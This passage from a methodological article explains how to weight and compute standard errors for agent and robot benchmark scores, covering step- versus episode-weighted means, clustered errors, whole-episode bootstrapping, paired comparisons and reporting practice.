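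The comparison with trials is weaker for online evaluation. In a trial, the treatment a hospital gives usually doesn't determine who its patients are, although Kahan and colleagues note that better-performing clusters may recruit more patients. In online evaluation, each agent generates its own steps, so the step-weighted means of two agents describe different sets of actions. A reviewer who will work with one of the agents may still want its step-weighted mean, but a comparison of the agents' ability should use the episode-weighted mean or the common weights described earlier.

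### Weights for tasks, suites and money

Researchers face the same choice with tasks, which are clusters of episodes. They can weight every episode equally or every task equally. The two averages are again equal when every task has the same number of episodes. *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) states this condition and meets it, with 100 or 150 episodes per task depending on the benchmark.

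LIBERO-Plus, which tests robots under changes such as different lighting or camera positions, has seven categories of unequal size. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore pool all its episodes in *RoboSeed*, a framework for evaluating robot models, and say so. *CASD* (2026), on training robots for tasks with several stages, also pools them. One of the paper's models succeeded in 7,238 of 10,030 episodes, or 72.2%, while a separate summary that aggregated the same run differently gave 72.36%.

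The difference is larger in *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies*. For the five systems in its main LIBERO-Plus comparison, the equally weighted average of the seven category scores is 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than the published overall score. If the published scores pool episodes, the larger categories must tend to be harder. The gap is so similar across the five systems that their ranking doesn't change.

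The weights can matter much more when systems have uneven strengths. *RoboAware* reports success in ten columns, eight for parts of LIBERO-Pro and one each for RoboSuite and RoboTwin, and its overall score is the plain average of the ten. ASPIRE, a rival system that controls robots by writing code, scored 80% on RoboSuite but 0% on RoboTwin's two-armed tasks. The last two columns of the table below come from the published scores and task counts.

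| System | Ten columns equally (published) | Every episode equally | Three benchmarks equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboAware | 77.0% | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| ASPIRE | 57.0% | 52.2% | 47.1% |
| Difference | 20.0 points | 24.8 points | 37.5 points |

RoboAware leads under all three weightings, but its lead nearly doubles between the first and the last. RoboSuite has only 4 of the 100 tasks, so when the three benchmarks count equally, each RoboSuite task has 20 times the weight of a LIBERO-Pro task.

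Weighting groups equally can still be sensible if the groups represent different abilities. *ManipScope* (2026), a test of how well robots follow instructions, averages success over the tasks in each of six families and then weights the families equally, so that a family with many tasks doesn't dominate. It also reports the pooled rate, which lets readers see how much the weights matter.

Jobs can also be weighted by price. An agent that completes nine jobs worth $100 each and fails one worth $9,100 has a success rate of 90% by job and 9% by value. A client who pays for finished work would care more about the second figure. Prices, like human task lengths, give every agent the same weights. But one expensive job can almost entirely determine the result, which makes the figure much less precise.

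### The standard error of a step-weighted mean

A standard error measures how much a mean would typically vary if researchers repeated the test on new samples. For the episode-weighted mean, it is the standard deviation of the episode scores divided by √N, where N is the number of episodes.

The binomial standard error of the step-weighted mean R, √(R(1 − R)/Σnᵢ), is too small when steps in the same episode are positively correlated. An agent that misreads a task, for example, may get many steps in a row wrong, and 20 such mistakes are weaker evidence about its general accuracy than 20 mistakes in different episodes. If each episode has m steps and the correlation between steps in the same episode is ρ, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the binomial variance. With 20 steps per episode and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the standard error 1.7 times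 as large.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies clustered standard errors, a method social scientists use, to language model evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of one model's score was 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he clustered them by passage. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

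For an agent, the episodes are the clusters. The step-weighted mean is a ratio of two sums, correct steps and all steps, and both would change with a new sample of episodes. For each episode, calculate the residual

eᵢ = nᵢ(yᵢ − R)

This is the episode's number of correct steps minus the number it would have at the overall rate. The standard error is then approximately

√(N/(N − 1) × Σeᵢ²) / Σnᵢ

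Miller's formula starts from the error for independent questions and adds the product of the two deviations for every pair of answers in a cluster. It gives nearly the same result because the deviations within an episode add up to eᵢ.

In the original example, the episodes have 2, 3 and 7 correct steps, and at the overall rate of 60% they would have 1.2, 2.4 and 8.4. The residuals are 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4, and their squares add up to 2.96. The standard error is √(1.5 × 2.96)/20, or 10.5 percentage points. The binomial formula gives 11.0 points, so here it is slightly too large rather than too small. But three episodes are too few to estimate either reliably, and a 95% interval based on the residuals would extend about 45 points on each side of the mean.

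### The effective number of episodes

Unequal weights also reduce precision. If every episode score has the same variance, the step-weighted mean is as precise as a plain average of

(Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ²

episodes. For lengths of 2, 4 and 14, this is 400/216, or 1.85 episodes instead of 3. This is the same measure as the N/(1 + c²) given earlier for training batches. With lengths as varied as those in *OSWorld-Pro*, 100 computer-use runs would count as about 73.

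The formula works for any weights. In the example with ten jobs, the effective number of jobs is only 1.2 when they are weighted by price, so the 9% figure is weak evidence of how the agent would do on another set of jobs.

The assumption of equal variance suits pass-or-fail outcomes better than step scores. A step success rate from a 40-step episode is usually more precise than one from a 4-step episode, because it averages over more actions. The effective number can then be too low, and the residual formula, which uses the actual scores, is more reliable.

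### Resampling whole episodes

The *bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. Each simulation draws N episodes at random from the N in the data, with replacement, so an episode can appear several times or not at all. The mean is then the number of correct steps in the drawn episodes divided by their total number of steps. The middle 95% of the means from thousands of simulations form a 95% interval. In the original example, drawing the long episode twice and the short one once would give a mean of 16/30, or 53%.

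Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the estimator or the sampling is complicated. For agents it is convenient because the same few lines of code give confidence intervals for both means, the difference between them and the length ratio.

When resampling, each draw has to take a whole episode. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests signals for judging the steps of long agent runs, resamples entire runs 1,000 times because the steps within a run are correlated. On runs by GPT-4o-mini, its best signal had an AUC of 0.723, with an interval from 0.668 to 0.779, and the second best had 0.717. These intervals are far too wide to establish which of two signals is better when they differ by only 0.006.

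Resampling units that are too small makes the intervals too narrow, and two papers have measured by how much. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) has pairs of models hold many conversations. In one comparison, resampling the pairings and then the conversations within them made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling conversations alone. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a model that predicts a robot's movements, found that pooling results from several training runs and resampling them as if they were separate trajectories narrowed the intervals by a factor of 1.42 on average, though this changed only 1 of 16 conclusions.

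Sometimes researchers no longer have the data needed for resampling. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had only the overall rates for sets of 670 model responses to 52 prompts. It calculated the intervals as if there were 52 observations, which makes them roughly three and a half times as wide as they would be with 670. This is cautious, since responses to the same prompt are not identical, but using 670 could overstate the precision.

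Repeated attempts at the same task also form a cluster. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with ten attempts at each, as *RoboAware* does, and the aim is to predict success on new tasks. If the chance of success varied evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a case Miller works through for questions, the 1,000 attempts would be only as informative as 250 single attempts at different tasks. More attempts make each task's result less subject to luck, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from which tasks the test happens to include.

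The unit of resampling doesn't have to match the unit of weighting. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), on the software that surrounds a language model in an agent, resamples whole tasks to compute its main intervals. It keeps all the matched results for each task together and gives every result equal weight in the mean. A researcher can likewise resample whole tasks and calculate a step-weighted mean for each resample.

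Very few episodes provide little information, whatever the method. With the three episodes in the original example, the bootstrap draws the worst episode all three times in 1 of 27 cases, and the best one equally often. Both outcomes occur more than 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from the worst episode's 50% to the best one's 100%. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* had four trajectories in many of its comparisons. Even when all four agreed in direction, the smallest p-value its exact test could produce was 0.125, so none of these comparisons could reach the usual 5% threshold. With ten episodes the minimum is 0.002.

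The usual formulas can also fail in small tests with independent results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In one of its examples, a 20-question test, an agent spells out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. If an agent got all 20 right, the standard formula would give error bars of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, would run from 84% to 100%.

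### Comparing two agents

Error bars matter most when the two averages rank agents differently, as they did earlier for agents A and B. B solved 55 of 100 tasks to A's 50, but its step-weighted success rate was 12 points lower because its failures ran twice as long.

If the agents attempted the same tasks, a comparison task by task can be more precise. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), on improving existing robot models, sorts each pair of episodes into four groups: both succeed, both fail, the new version *rescues* a failure, or it *harms* a success. The gain is the share rescued minus the share harmed. Suppose B rescues 15 of A's failures and harms 10 of its successes. For the step-weighted means, the paired calculation divides each agent's residual on a task by that agent's total steps, subtracts one result from the other, and adds up the squares of these differences. The standard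 errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Method | Episode-weighted difference (+5.0) | Step-weighted difference (−12.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial over steps | Not applicable | 2.0 |
| By episode, agents treated separately | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| By episode, paired by task | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The step-weighted difference is 1.7 standard errors without pairing and 2.5 with it, though the binomial formula overstates it as six. The paired result is fairly good evidence that a smaller share of B's steps goes into finished tasks. B's lead in completed tasks is only one standard error even with pairing, so 100 tasks are too few to show that B solves more.

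Pairing helps most when the agents succeed on the same tasks. If B had solved every task that A did and five more, the standard error on its 5-point lead would fall to 2.2 points. But the result would depend on just five tasks, and an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that computes paired and clustered standard errors from a table of individual items.

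### What to report

A benchmark paper can deal with most of these problems in a few lines and one data file.

1. Name the weight. "Every episode counts once" is clearer than "macro average", especially since papers on the same benchmark have put different averages under one label. Use the same weight in every comparison, as Wardrop advised for speeds, and name the denominator of any violation rate.

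2. Give both means, with standard errors calculated from whole episodes or tasks. Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For agents, that means the numbers of tasks, episodes and steps.

3. Give episode lengths separately for successes and failures. In *RoboAware*'s preliminary tests on RoboSuite, the model with the shortest runs, StarVLA, averaged 200 steps and completed none of its four tasks, while one called PRTS averaged 576 and completed one. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* gives the mean length of successful episodes, averaged over tasks, and says how many tasks had any successes to include.

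4. State the step limit and how many episodes reached it. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how edits to an agent's record of its past actions affect its later work. With a limit of 24 steps, 60% of runs used every step after a truthful note about an error, compared with 80% after an edit that falsely presented the error as fixed. The main effect they measured was 26 points after 6 steps and 22 points at the limit. On a second benchmark, a limit of 30 steps stopped only 4 of 1,040 runs.

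5. Release one row per episode, with the task, the outcome, the number of steps and, where graders judged them, the number of correct steps. Ma and colleagues propose publishing success counts for each task along with the step limits and the rules for excluding runs. Those counts are enough to average over tasks or episodes, but a step-weighted mean and its standard error also require the length of every episode.
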